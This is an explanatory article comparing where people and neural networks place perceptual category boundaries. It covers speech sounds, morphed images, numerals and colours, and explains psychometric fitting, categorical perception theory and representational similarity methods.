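# Where Models and Humans Draw Perceptual Category Boundaries

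## What is a category boundary, and how is it measured?

A *category boundary* is the point on a continuum at which an observer, human or machine, is equally likely to give either of two labels. Much of what people see and hear varies continuously, but they sort it into named categories. The wavelength of light changes smoothly across a rainbow, for example, yet English speakers see red, yellow, green and blue. Speech sounds also shade into one another, and image software can turn a duck into a rabbit in small steps. Artificial neural networks, which learn from examples to label pictures or sounds, must also divide such continua into categories.

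A person and a network can agree on every clear example and still switch labels at different points between those examples. Some researchers compare these switching points to test networks as models of human perception. Others hope that a network that categorizes things as people do will also fail less often on unfamiliar input. These comparisons use the human boundary as the reference, but it is not necessarily correct, since people differ on where it lies.

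### One continuum, two tasks

The syllables /ba/ and /pa/ differ largely in voice onset time, the delay between the opening of the lips and the first vibration of the vocal folds. *Moving away from deficiency models* (Kutlu, Chiu and McMurray, 2022) reports that in English the delay is near 0 milliseconds for /b/ and near 60 for /p/, and that listeners switch from hearing one to hearing the other at about 20. Other languages divide the same continuum at different points. For Spanish, *Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years* (Kutlu, Kim and McMurray, 2025) gives a /b/ centred on −60 milliseconds, meaning the voice starts before the lips open, and a /p/ centred on 10. A sound with a delay of 10 milliseconds is therefore a /b/ to an English speaker but a typical /p/ in Spanish.

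To find the boundary, an experimenter makes a series of sounds whose delays lie between the two ends and runs an *identification task*. The listener hears one sound at a time, in random order, and says which syllable it was. Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice because the listener must pick one of two answers and can't say "don't know". The boundary is the delay at which half the answers are /pa/.

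In a *discrimination task*, the listener compares sounds without labeling them. In the common ABX version, the listener hears sound A, then sound B, then a sound X that repeats one of them, and says which one X matches. The task measures how small a difference the listener can hear, and whether that depends on where in the range of sounds the difference falls.

*The discrimination of speech sounds within and across phoneme boundaries* (Liberman, Harris and colleagues, 1957) combined the two tasks. Its syllables ran in equal steps from /be/ through /de/ to /ge/, with each step changing a brief glide in one of the voice's resonant frequencies. According to *Categorical perception* (Goldstone and Hendrickson, 2009), listeners switched abruptly from /be/ to /de/ around the fourth step and from /de/ to /ge/ around the ninth or tenth. Their ABX accuracy peaked near the same places, although every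 pair in a given comparison was equally far apart on the physical scale. *Categorical perception* means that two stimuli a given distance apart are easier to tell apart when they lie on different sides of a category boundary than when they lie on the same side. On the /ba/–/pa/ series, a listener easily tells 10 milliseconds from 30 but has trouble telling 40 from 60.

The strongest version of the idea holds that people compare sounds only through their labels. Suppose a listener silently labels A, B and X. If A and B got different labels, the listener matches X by its label. If they got the same label, the listener guesses. Write p₁ for the probability of labelling A as /b/ and p₂ for the probability of labelling B as /b/. Adding up the cases gives

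P(correct) = ½ × [1 + (p₁ − p₂)²]

If two sounds are both always labeled /b/, the formula predicts 50% correct discrimination, which is chance. If one is labeled /b/ 90% of the time and the other 10%, it predicts 82%. Real listeners rarely fit the formula. Goldstone and Hendrickson report that people discriminate better than their labels predict, so listeners must also keep some of the acoustic detail. The fit improves when they have to hold the sounds in memory for longer, presumably because the detail fades faster than the label.

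Categorical perception comes in degrees, and it is separate from having a category boundary. Any observer forced to choose between two labels will switch from one to the other somewhere along the continuum. Finding out whether perception also sharpens around that point requires a discrimination task, for both networks and people.

### The psychometric function

If one plots the share of /pa/ answers against voice onset time, the points usually trace an S. The curve through them is a *psychometric function*, which gives the probability of a response at each level of a stimulus. A common choice is the logistic curve:

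P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(x − PSE)))

Here x is the position on the continuum, scaled from 0 to 1, and P is the probability of giving the second label. PSE stands for *point of subjective equality*. When x equals the PSE, the exponent is zero and P is one half, so the PSE is the measured category boundary. The number b determines the *slope*, or how sharply the curve rises, which is b/4 at the boundary. Speech researchers sometimes report a width instead. *Examining the Relationship Between Speech Perception, Production Distinctness, and Production Variability* (2021) uses the distance over which P rises from 25% to 75%, which is about 2.2/b for a logistic curve.

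The two quantities are independent. Changing the PSE slides the whole curve sideways, and changing b makes it steeper or shallower around the same point. For example, if a person has a PSE of 0.50 and b = 15, the exponent at x = 0.45 is 0.75, which gives 1/(1 + 2.12), or 32%. If a model has a PSE of 0.40 and b = 30, the exponent at the same x is −1.5, which gives 1/(1 + 0.22), or 82%.

| Position x | Person gives second label | Model gives second label |
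|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.30 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.40 | 18% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 32% | 82% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.60 | 82% | over 99% |
| 1.00 | over 99% | over 99% |

These observers would score the same on an ordinary accuracy test that used clear examples from the two ends. Between 0.40 and 0.50, though, they mostly give opposite answers because their PSEs differ. If the model had kept its steep slope but shared the person's PSE of 0.50, it would have given the second label 18% of the time at x = 0.45. It would then have favored the same label as the person, but more consistently.

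A PSE also means little without the scale used to measure it. The English boundary of 20 milliseconds lies a third of the way from a typical /b/ to a typical /p/, but this doesn't mean that listeners are biased. In a series of blended images, the midpoint depends on the blending software. The PSEs of two observers can be compared if both received the same stimuli.

A single wrong response can greatly change an estimate of slope. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, give the example of an observer who has nearly finished six blocks of a visual detection task, about fifty trials each, with a perfect score at the strongest stimulus. On the last trial the observer blinks and guesses wrong. If the fitted curve has to reach 100%, that one trial lowers its slope from 1.045 to 0.560. Wichmann and Hill correct for this by adding a parameter for such lapses, which they let vary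 between 0 and 6%. The slope is then 1.062, almost unchanged. A careful comparison with a network, which has no such lapses, allows for them in the human data, because otherwise human boundaries will look less sharp than they are.

Even a well-estimated slope is hard to interpret. Two listeners can produce the same shallow curve for different reasons. One has noisy hearing, so a delay of 15 milliseconds sometimes registers as 25 and gets the other label. The other accurately hears the sound as 60% /b/-like and answers /b/ 60% of the time. Kutlu and colleagues point out that a forced-choice task cannot distinguish these two cases. A steep curve doesn't prove all-or-nothing perception either, because a listener with finely graded impressions who always picks the likelier label will also produce one. Eye tracking suggests that people do have such graded impressions. Listeners who went on to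 click a picture of a beach looked more at a picture of a peach when the delay was 10 milliseconds than when it was 0.

Replacing the two buttons with a sliding scale helps separate noisy hearing from graded categories. For an ambiguous sound, someone with noisy hearing and sharp categories will jump between the ends of the scale from trial to trial, while someone with graded categories will keep choosing the same spot in the middle. The 2025 study by Kutlu and colleagues used such scales with 225 American schoolchildren and found that the curves became shallower and the answers more consistent with age. Earlier forced-choice studies had found that curves steepened with age, and many researchers had taken a steep curve as a sign of mature listening.

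Researchers still disagree about how much of an ordinary forced-choice slope comes from noise. *Hearing in categories and speech perception at the “cocktail party”* (2025) found almost no correlation (r = 0.06) between listeners' forced-choice slopes and the scatter of their answers on a sliding scale. Loud noise in the sound itself can flatten the curve. In *Effects of Noise on the Behavioral and Neural Categorization of Speech* (2020), slopes held steady when the noise was as loud as the speech and fell only when it was 5 decibels louder. In comparisons with networks, it is sensible to treat a steeper slope as a description of the curve and to require further evidence before calling the steeper observer "more categorical".

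### How to get an answer from a model

A *classifier* is a network that assigns each input a probability for every label in a fixed list, so it doesn't directly choose between two categories as a human participant does. Its list may hold 1,000 labels, including several kinds of duck. Researchers usually keep only the labels of interest and rescale their probabilities to add up to one. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, used this approach for images that blended a duck and a rabbit. They averaged each classifier's probabilities over two duck labels and over three rabbit labels, then divided the rabbit average by the sum of both averages. For each image, they drew a random "duck" or "rabbit" response, using the result as the probability of "rabbit". They repeated this for as many simulated participants as they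 had human ones, and fitted the same kind of curve to the human and simulated responses.

Each step relies on an assumption. Rescaling discards the probability the classifier assigned to other labels. If it gives 0.8% to rabbit, 0.2% to duck and 99% to other labels such as "teapot", the rescaled answer is 80% rabbit. A person in a forced-choice task can't answer "teapot" either, but unlike the classifier, they know they are choosing between rabbit and duck. The pooling rule also affects the boundary. With three rabbit labels and two duck labels, adding the probabilities instead of averaging them multiplies the odds of "rabbit" by 1.5, which moves the PSE by about 0.014 for a curve with b = 30.

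The boldest assumption is that a probability inside a classifier corresponds to a frequency in human behaviour. A person's 80% is a count over many trials, whereas a standard classifier outputs the same 80% every time it processes the image. It becomes a frequency only because the experimenter draws responses at random with that probability. If the experimenter instead took the classifier's top label each time, the curve for a single smooth series of images would become a vertical step at the same PSE. The slope can also depend on temperature, a constant that can be included in the formula for converting a classifier's raw scores into probabilities. With one label per category, doubling the temperature halves the slope b and leaves the PSE unchanged. A difference in boundary between a person and a classifier is therefore firmer evidence than a difference in slope. Hu and colleagues call the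 two response formats inherently different and offer their method as a workable approximation.

*Vision-language models* (VLMs), trained on images and text together, can answer questions about an image, so experiments on them can be much closer to those on humans. The experimenter shows the image, asks which of two labels fits, repeats the query many times with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counts how often it picks each label. Near the boundary, the standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 queries and 5 with 100. Without the randomness, repeating an identical query adds no information and the curve becomes a step again. The method assumes that this randomness can stand in for a person's variation from trial to trial, and that the answers depend on the picture. A model may favour whichever label the question mentions first, which would shift the PSE for reasons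 unrelated to vision, so the experimenter has to alternate the order.

A third method measures distances between a network's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each image or sound, instead of using its answers. The distance between neighbouring steps of a continuum serves as a proxy for discrimination, with a larger distance meaning that the network separates those stimuli more. For identification, each stimulus can be assigned to the end of the continuum whose representation is nearer. This method works on networks that have no labels, but it assumes that distance determines choice, and the experimenter must choose a layer and a measure of distance. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, warn that decisions about where in a system to look can radically change the result.

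### Comparing similarities

Many studies of human and machine perception measure *representational alignment* rather than category boundaries. This broader measure is the degree to which two systems treat the same pairs of items as similar or different. Comparing a brain with a network is difficult because nobody knows which artificial unit should correspond to which neuron, or whether any does.

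*Representational similarity analysis* avoids the problem by comparing distances. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe the procedure in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. Researchers present the same stimuli to both systems and record the pattern of activity that each stimulus evokes. For every pair of stimuli, they compute how dissimilar the two patterns are, often as one minus their correlation, and enter the result in a table. With 92 images, the table has 4,186 different pairs. Each system gets its own table, and the last step is to correlate the two. Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation, which compares only the order in which the two systems rank the pairs from most to least alike. The tables can come from brain scans, a network layer or behaviour, such as how often people confuse two objects. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned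 representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses this method to compare networks with human brain scans, macaque recordings and human similarity judgements, and fits no parameters to any of them.

Researchers ask people to arrange pictures by similarity, to rate the similarity of pairs on a numerical scale, or to do an *odd-one-out task*, in which the observer sees three items and picks the least similar one. The largest collection of odd-one-out judgements belongs to THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people. That is under half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets, so most triplets have no human answer. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), for example, calculates a network's choice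 by comparing its representations of the three objects, finding the two that point in the most similar direction, and counting the remaining object as the odd one out. Random choices would match people a third of the time.

No model can match people every time, because people disagree with one another. If 60% of participants pick the first item of a triplet, 30% the second and 10% the third, a model that always gives the same answer can score at most 60%. The *noise ceiling* is the best score a model could reach given such disagreement, and a raw score is hard to interpret without it. Researchers commonly estimate it by checking how well the average of all the other participants predicts each one. Despite the name, the disagreement may not be random. If half the participants consistently sort by colour and half by use, the ceiling will still be low.

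Whether the researchers adjusted the model first matters just as much. One popular adjustment stretches and rotates a network's representations to fit the odd-one-out data as well as possible. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compared networks before and after such fitting. Before fitting, the dissimilarity tables of different networks typically correlated at only 0.2 to 0.5. Fitting moved the networks towards one shared arrangement. A high score after fitting therefore shows that human-like similarities can be recovered from a network, but it is much weaker evidence of how the network arranged things on its own.

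Even when representations align perfectly without any fitting, category boundaries can differ. Suppose the person and the model from the table above both represent each stimulus by its position x. Every distance is then the same for both, so representational similarity analysis gives a correlation of 1. Given the odd-one-out triplet 0, 0.45 and 1, both reject the item at 1, because 0.45 is nearer to 0. But the person's boundary is at 0.50 and the model's is at 0.40, so the person usually gives the item at 0.45 the label that belongs to 0, while the model usually gives it the label that belongs to 1. The distances don't determine where the labels change, because each observer sets the boundary in a further step.

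The gap is wider in practice because the standard similarity data contain few in-between cases. The 1,854 objects in THINGS form about 1.7 million pairs, including duck and rabbit. The score takes in the distance between those two, but not how either system would label an animal halfway between them. Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution that shape and texture go together so reliably in natural photographs that two systems relying on different features can appear aligned.

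Two observers can agree on a boundary while relying on different features. Both may switch from duck to rabbit at 0.45, one going by the ears and the other by the fur, but they will disagree when shown a duck with fur.

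## Do networks grow more sensitive near a category boundary?

Categorical perception requires both a category boundary and sharper discrimination near it, so a network can have a boundary without showing categorical perception. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021) argued in *Categorical Perception: A Groundwork for Deep Learning* that almost any system that learns to classify well, whether a brain or software, should develop this sharper discrimination.

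### Why learning should stretch the boundary region

Suppose items vary along one dimension x and belong to one of two overlapping categories. At low values of x nearly every item belongs to the first category, at high values nearly every item belongs to the second, and in between either is possible. The network has a coding layer, whose units respond to the item, and a decision layer, which turns their activity into a probability for each category. The coding units are noisy, so the same item produces slightly different activity each time. Biological neurons are naturally noisy, while many artificial networks are noisy only during training, when dropout switches off units at random.

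This noise does little harm deep inside a category, because an obvious 4 that registers as a slightly different 4 still gets the right label. Near the boundary, the same amount of noise can push an item into the wrong category. A network with limited precision therefore makes the fewest errors if it concentrates that precision near the boundary.

To make this exact, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal start from cross-entropy, the standard training penalty, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Its average over all items has three parts. One is a constant that reflects the overlap between the categories, and no network can reduce it. The *decoding cost* measures how far the decision layer falls short of the best use of the activity it receives. The *coding cost* is the information about the category that the item carries but the coding layer has lost. If the coding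 layer has many units and the items vary along few relevant dimensions, the coding cost is approximately

½ ∫ [C(x) / N(x)] p(x) dx

Here p(x) is how common items are at x. C(x) and N(x) are both Fisher information, which measures how quickly a probability distribution changes with x. The neural Fisher information N(x) is large where a small step in x clearly changes the activity of the coding units, relative to their noise. The category Fisher information C(x) is large where a small step changes the category probabilities. C(x) depends only on the categories, so the network can lower the loss only by raising N(x), which helps most where C(x) is high and items are common.

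The category Fisher information is a sum over the categories:

C(x) = Σ P′(category | x)² / P(category | x)

P(category | x) is the share of items at x that belong to the category, and P′ is the slope of that share. With two categories, the shares are P and 1 − P, and their slopes are equal and opposite. The sum becomes

C(x) = P′² / P + P′² / (1 − P) = P′² / [P(1 − P)]

Now let P follow a logistic curve with steepness k, which plays the same part as b in the psychometric function. The slope of a logistic curve is P′ = kP(1 − P), and substituting this gives

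C(x) = k²P(1 − P)

At the boundary, where P = 0.5, this is 0.25k². It falls to 0.0475k², about a fifth of the boundary value, where P = 0.95, and to about a twenty-fifth of the boundary value where P = 0.99.

How far the network should stretch its representation depends on what limits it. Under one constraint from information theory, the best N(x) equals C(x), and under others it only rises with C(x). For example, if a network divides a fixed total of sensitivity between two equally common items, one at the boundary and one where P = 0.95, the loss is lowest when the boundary item gets 2.3 times as much as the other. The loss is then 13% lower than with an even split. An ideal observer's ability to tell apart two nearby stimuli grows with the square root of N(x), so a fivefold difference in N(x) makes a small step about 2.3 times as discriminable at the boundary, and a 2.3-fold difference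 makes it 1.5 times as discriminable.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, extended the argument to networks with many layers. Such a network is not given the dimension x, so it must find the relevant dimensions in the raw image as well as stretch them. They also found that the peak of C(x) need not lie exactly on the boundary. It does if two bell-shaped categories are equally common and equally spread out. If one is more spread out, the peak moves towards it. In one of their examples, the categories centre on −1 and 1, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9. The boundary is at about −0.09 and the peak at about 0.01, a gap of 5% of the distance between the centres. The gap can be much larger if one category varies far more than the other. Finding the most discriminable pair on a continuum therefore locates the boundary only approximately.

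The derivation assumes that the network adapts to the full distribution of items, but a real network learns from a finite sample. It also assumes a very wide coding layer. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary networks behave this way.

### Tests in image classifiers

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021) tested networks of increasing size. Because N(x) is hard to compute in a deep network, they instead measured the distance between a layer's activity patterns for each pair of neighbouring stimuli on a continuum, defined as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two patterns. The smallest network, with 128 hidden units, learned to separate two overlapping categories on a line. After training, evenly spaced inputs produced the largest distances near the boundary.

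To make images halfway between two handwritten digits, such as a 4 and a 9, the researchers used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. They moved in small steps from one digit's code to the other's, since overlaying the two images would only give a double exposure. Before training, the classifier's distances between neighboring images in the series from 4 to 9 were roughly equal. After training, they peaked where the classifier switched from one label to the other. The same peak appeared in the average of 1,650 series between various pairs of digits. It appeared in all three of the classifier's hidden layers and was most pronounced in the deepest.

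The next classifier learned to tell cats from dogs using 25,000 photographs and reached 95% accuracy. Its test images morphed from a dog to a cat, then to a second cat, a second dog, and back to the first dog, so they covered changes both within and between species. In the last hidden layer, responses to neighbouring images differed much only when the images were on opposite sides of the cat–dog boundary. Responses in the first layers didn't peak at the boundary, and changed most where a tongue appeared, which altered many pixels but not the species.

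The researchers also tested VGG16, a larger network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. They compared distances between images of the same category with distances between images of different categories, rather than using morphs. In an untrained copy, the two sets of distances overlapped by the same amount at every layer. In the trained network, the overlap shrank with depth, although the first few layers barely differed from those of the untrained copy.

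The comparison with untrained networks is the strongest part of this evidence. A morphing program may change an image more at some steps than at others, which could produce a peak on its own. An untrained network receives the same uneven steps, so a peak that appears only after training must come from learning. In a control experiment on digits, the categories still separated with depth when dropout was removed.

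One weakness was that the stand-in for N(x) ignored noise. In 2025 Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal calculated N(x) exactly for a digit classifier with noise in its last hidden layer, using a series of 31 images that morphs from a 4 to a 9. Apart from a scale factor, the two measures gave almost the same curve. Both studies centred their analysis on the network's own boundary, and no people labelled the morphs. They therefore show that classifiers become more sensitive near the point where they switch categories, but not whether people would switch at the same point.

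### When learning changes little

A network can learn some categories without increasing the distance between items on either side of the boundary. In *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018) studied when this increase should be large or small. Their stimuli were lists of 10 to 100 two-valued features. Some features always differed between the two categories, and the rest were random. The network first learned to reproduce the stimuli without labels, as a person might become familiar with objects by looking at them. It then learned the labels with feedback, and the researchers measured how distances between stimuli in its hidden layer changed between the two stages.

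When only a few features mattered, feedback generally moved the categories apart and drew each one's members together, because the network gave more weight to the useful features and less to the others. When most features mattered, familiarity alone had already separated the categories, and the labels changed little. Thériault and colleagues compare this to learning the words "cat" and "car". Cats and cars look so different that knowing their names doesn't help anyone tell them apart. A network can therefore have a good boundary but show almost no warping due to category learning.

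Learning a new category does seem to produce the effect in people. *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates* (2018) describes people who practiced sorting visual textures into two groups by trial and error. Those who succeeded judged textures from different groups to be less alike than before. They also judged textures from the same group to be more alike, though this change was smaller. Those who failed had also seen the textures but showed no significant change.

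In *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features*, Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with line drawings of fish, which participants had to classify as "kailfish" or "limfish". Before and after 200 training trials, participants rated how different two fish looked on a scale from 1 to 9. Among the 35 who learned the categories during training, ratings rose by 1.5 points for fish of different kinds and fell by 1.2 for fish of the same kind. Among the 57 who did not, ratings rose by less than half a point for fish of different kinds and did not change for fish of the same kind. The size of the effect did not depend on the proportion of useful features, although the researchers had expected it to, based on the 2018 network model.

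These ratings may not reflect perception, because someone who has just learned that two fish have different names may call them more different without seeing them differently. Brain recordings gave some support to a change in vision. An early response, 80 to 140 milliseconds after a fish appeared, grew in successful learners, and people with a larger increase showed more separation and compression. But a later response, which researchers usually link to decisions, explained more of the differences between people in this effect (13%, against 5.5% for the early response). The two responses also rose together, so the recordings don't show how much of the change was perceptual.

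### A boundary that comes from notation

Networks may develop a stretched boundary without being trained on category labels. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) looked for one at 10 and at 100, where written numbers gain a digit. The study used six small open language models from 2024, with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters: two versions of Llama 3 and one model each from the Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families. Cacioli put numerals from 4 to 20 and from 70 to 130 into ordinary sentences, such as one reporting a number of cases, and measured the distance between each model's internal representations of every pair.

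Cacioli compared two predictions of these distances. The first used only the difference between the numbers' logarithms, so that 4 and 8 are as far apart as 8 and 16. The second added a boundary term of 1.0 whenever the numbers had different numbers of digits. Cacioli fixed this term in advance, so the second prediction had no extra freedom to fit the data. But the term is large. With natural logarithms, it increases the distance between 9 and 10 from 0.11 to 1.11, which is more than the 0.81 between 4 and 9. Because the comparison used only the ranking of the distances, the second prediction in effect ranks every pair with different digit counts as further apart than every pair with the same count.

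The second prediction fitted better in all six models, at every layer in the main test. Around 10, the average gain in correlation was only 0.02 to 0.09, partly because logarithms alone already gave correlations as high as 0.93. Around 100, it was 0.16 to 0.48. Cacioli attributes the larger gain to a bigger change in format at 100, but the two ranges are hard to compare. Numbers from 4 to 20 differ by up to a factor of five, while those from 70 to 130 differ by less than a factor of two, so magnitude can account for less of the variation in the second range.

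Two false boundaries, at 15 and 150, served as controls. Adding a boundary term at 15 made the fit worse in every model, while adding one at 150 improved it slightly, by 0.01 to 0.04. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama, the gain at 150 (0.017) was not far below the gain at the real boundary of 10 (0.023). The evidence for an effect at 10 therefore rests mainly on the control at 15, which used a similar range of numbers.

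Cacioli also tested temperatures from −20 to 100°C, with a boundary between cold and hot at about 22°C. Adding a boundary term made the average fit worse in all six models. Cacioli argues that a change in written format is enough to warp a model's representation, but knowing a pair of words such as "hot" and "cold" is not, at least in this setting. The temperature test only weakly supports the claim about word pairs. Cacioli acknowledges that people disagree on where hot begins. The series also contained minus signs and a three-digit number, which could mask a small step at 22°C.

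"Format-driven" warping can also be learned, since the term means only that nobody trained the model to sort numbers by length. Language models read text as *tokens*, chunks that each have an arbitrary identifying number. In four of the model families, 9 takes one token fewer than 10. Llama uses a single token for each, and for 99 and 100, yet it showed the effect at both boundaries. Llama never receives the separate digits of these numbers, so it must have learned what sets 10 apart from 9 from the way people use them in text. The version of Llama without instruction tuning had similar warping, so the learning took place during the initial training on text.

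Most of the models failed to name the category when asked. In a forced choice between "one digit" and "two digits", Gemma switched exactly at 10 and Qwen at 11 or 12. The instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Phi never switched clearly, although their representations were warped at the boundary. Cacioli calls this "structural" categorical perception. The failure may reflect how the questions were asked more than what the models represent, because some models strongly favoured the answer in a particular position, and only Qwen gave consistent boundaries across three wordings.

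Cacioli could not evaluate the planned test of discrimination, which asked six models which of two numbers was larger. Four models answered at least 99.9% of the questions correctly, leaving no room for an advantage at the boundary, and the other two performed at chance. Cacioli had specified in advance that either outcome would rule out the test. Cacioli instead compared how strongly the models preferred one answer over the other. Five of the six had a stronger preference when the numbers had different digit counts, even at matched logarithmic distances. But a number with more digits is always larger, so digit count directly helps to answer this question. A same-or-different task would have been closer to the experiments on people.

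The study provides good evidence that distances inside the models are uneven, but no evidence that the models tell numbers apart better at the boundary in the sense psychologists mean. It tested only text and had no human participants. It also gives some reason to doubt that the most warped layers have the most influence on the models' preferences. In the instruction-tuned Llama, shifting the representation along the one-digit/two-digit direction changed the strength of the model's preferences by 0.62 at layer 5 but by only 0.02 at layer 16, although the warping was stronger in the middle and later layers.

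### The dispute over the human effect

Researchers disagree about whether people hear speech in categories, which makes it harder to compare networks with people. The idea appealed to early researchers because, as Kutlu and colleagues explain, the same speech sound varies with the speaker's rate and the sounds around it. Discarding that variation early would make the listener's job easier. McMurray (2022) rejects this idea in *The myth of categorical perception*. McMurray and others argue that listeners hear speech sounds as a matter of degree, and that the standard tasks make perception look more categorical than it is.

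Measured sensitivity near a category boundary depends heavily on the discrimination task. The ABX task relies on memory, which favours labels over acoustic detail. *Grouping in object recognition* describes an easier task, in which the listener hears one sound per trial and says which of two fixed sounds it was. In this task, people could detect far smaller differences in voice onset time, and their sensitivity was unrelated to the category boundaries of their language.

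Other findings support a position between the extremes. According to *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks*, the classic pattern is more reliable for consonants than for vowels, and many researchers have long accepted that listeners hear speech both continuously and categorically. Some of the disagreement comes from the term "categorical perception", which can mean either the peak in discrimination or the theory that labels cause that peak. *Internal structure of intonational categories* therefore uses "phoneme boundary effect" for the peak alone.

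Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal suggest an explanation for the peak that doesn't rely on category labels. If discrimination draws on the coding layers, which learning has made more sensitive near the boundary, people should discriminate best there but still notice differences within a category. This fits the old finding that listeners discriminate better than their labels predict. It doesn't explain why the peak should disappear in an easy task, unless listeners can also draw on earlier stages of processing that learning has hardly changed.

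These disputes weaken any claim that a network is human-like because the distances between its representations grow near a category boundary. Comparing two activity patterns inside a network doesn't rely on memory, so the easier listening task may be the fairer human comparison, and in that task people's discrimination did not peak at the boundary. A network with a strong peak could therefore be less human-like than a network without one.

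Researchers can also choose which layer to compare with people. The cat–dog classifier had no peak in its early layers and an almost complete division in its last, so a researcher who picks the layer after seeing the human result could match nearly any result. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal cite recordings that give some independent reason to expect a similar progression in people. Activity in the brainstem followed gradual changes in a vowel, while later activity in the cortex grouped the sounds by category. This order of processing resembles the network's, but it doesn't show which layer corresponds to what a listener consciously hears.

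If the theory is right, any efficient classifier should show a peak in sensitivity near a category boundary, so finding one does little to separate good models of people from bad ones. The peak's position is more informative. A network trained on English and one trained on Spanish should both become more sensitive near the boundary between /b/ and /p/, but at different voice onset times, and only the English-trained network should match an English listener.

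## Do models divide colours and speech sounds where people do?

To compare the positions of boundaries, researchers need a continuum that both people and networks have divided, such as the circle of hues.

### Colour boundaries in a network that knows no colour names

De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues looked for colour categories in a network that had never learned a colour name (*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, 2022). The network, ResNet-18, had learned to sort photographs from the ImageNet database into 1,000 kinds of object. The researchers replaced its last layer, which names the object, with one that sorted colours, and left the rest unchanged. They trained the new layer on pictures of a coloured word on a grey background. Each class covered a narrow band of hues, and the bands together made up 20% of the hue circle. The researchers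 then tested hues from the whole circle and recorded where the network's answers switched from one class to the next.

The new layer has to switch somewhere between two training bands, so a switch there is little evidence that the network has colour categories. The researchers therefore moved the bands around the circle in small steps and retrained the layer each time. The boundaries would move with the bands if the network represented hue as a smooth continuum, but stay where they were if its earlier layers already grouped hues together. Over 900 training runs, with four to nine classes, the boundaries mostly stayed in place and clustered at seven points. The pattern was not perfectly categorical, since it overlapped by 74% with a simulation of a network trained directly on the seven colour categories and by 48% with a simulation in which the boundaries followed the training colours.

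A second method used an algorithm that started with random sets of seven boundaries and kept those whose categories the network learned fastest, on the assumption that colours from one category are easier to group. The final boundaries were close to the original ones except between green and turquoise, which is also where people differ most from one another.

Ten people then did a similar task on a tablet, tapping whichever of seven disks looked most like the colour in the centre. The hues of the disks changed from trial to trial, but people's boundaries also stayed in place, with narrow categories between red and yellow and a broad green, as in the network. However, two of the ten had co-written the study, and the evidence that people match the network is mainly that their plots look alike. The statistical test showed that the ten people agreed with one another, but not how closely the network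 agreed with them.

De Vries and colleagues argue that colour categories emerge because they help with recognising objects. As a control, they trained the same kind of network on the same images to tell natural scenes from man-made ones, and its colour boundaries did not resemble human ones. But the tasks also differed in their number of categories, and choosing between two kinds of scene may require much less information about colour than choosing among 1,000 objects. The researchers also found that simply clustering the colours in the photographs reproduced some of the boundaries, so part of the pattern may come from which colours are common in pictures.

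### How much does language add?

Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, tried to measure how much of human colour naming a network can reproduce without language. The study used a four-item version of the odd-one-out task. Akbarinia first trained a simple classifier to use a network's internal activity to pick which of four shapes had a different colour, then tested it on trials with no correct answer. In one such trial, two shapes had the colour being tested, the third had the most typical red, and the fourth had the most typical orange. If the classifier picked the orange shape as the odd one out, Akbarinia counted the test colour as closer to red.

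Akbarinia repeated this for all 28 pairs of eight colour categories, with 2,904 shapes and the two typical colours in both orders, giving 162,624 trials per test colour. The test colours were Munsell chips, which are standard colour samples. A network's score was the share of 209 chips that it put in the same category as people had in two earlier studies. Guessing would score 12.5%.

| System | Agreement with people |
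|---|---|
| Nearest typical colour by red, green and blue values | 68% |
| ResNet50 trained on ImageNet | 68% |
| Best network trained on ImageNet | 76% |
| Worst and best of 24 networks trained on different visual tasks | 16% and 82% |
| CLIP, vision layers only | 89% |
| CLIP, choosing among colour phrases | 95% |
| Best formula fitted to human colour naming | 98% |

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network trained together to match pictures with captions. Akbarinia concludes that vision alone explains about 80% of the human data and language accounts for the rest.

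The 80% is less impressive given that assigning each chip to the nearest typical colour already gives 68%, as the first row of the table shows. One of the two ImageNet networks did no better than that. The task gives each system the centres of the eight human categories, so it only has to divide the space between them. De Vries and colleagues did not give their network these centres. Still, the networks seem to have learned something beyond the raw colour values. When Akbarinia counted only high-confidence answers, the nearest-colour rule's accuracy fell to a third, while the networks' accuracy barely changed.

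The share credited to language is also uncertain. CLIP learned from different pictures as well as from captions, so either could explain the gap between 76% and 89%. The 89% and 95% figures both come from CLIP, but the first is for picking the odd one out and the second is for choosing among phrases such as "This is a red shape". One network's results on a picture of a rainbow hint at what text might add. A middle layer divided most of the rainbow as people do but treated nearly all of the purple and pink stretch as purple, while the language layer separated the two colours.

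The 24 networks trained on different visual tasks allow a cleaner comparison, because they shared one design and one set of about four million images, mostly of indoor scenes. Networks that classified objects or scenes came closest to human categories. Those that judged depth or found the edges of three-dimensional objects did moderately well, and those that found edges in the flat image scored near chance. Colour categories therefore seem to depend on the task a network is trained on, but object recognition is not the only task that produces them. Scene classification also produced them, unlike the two-way scene task that de Vries and colleagues used as a control.

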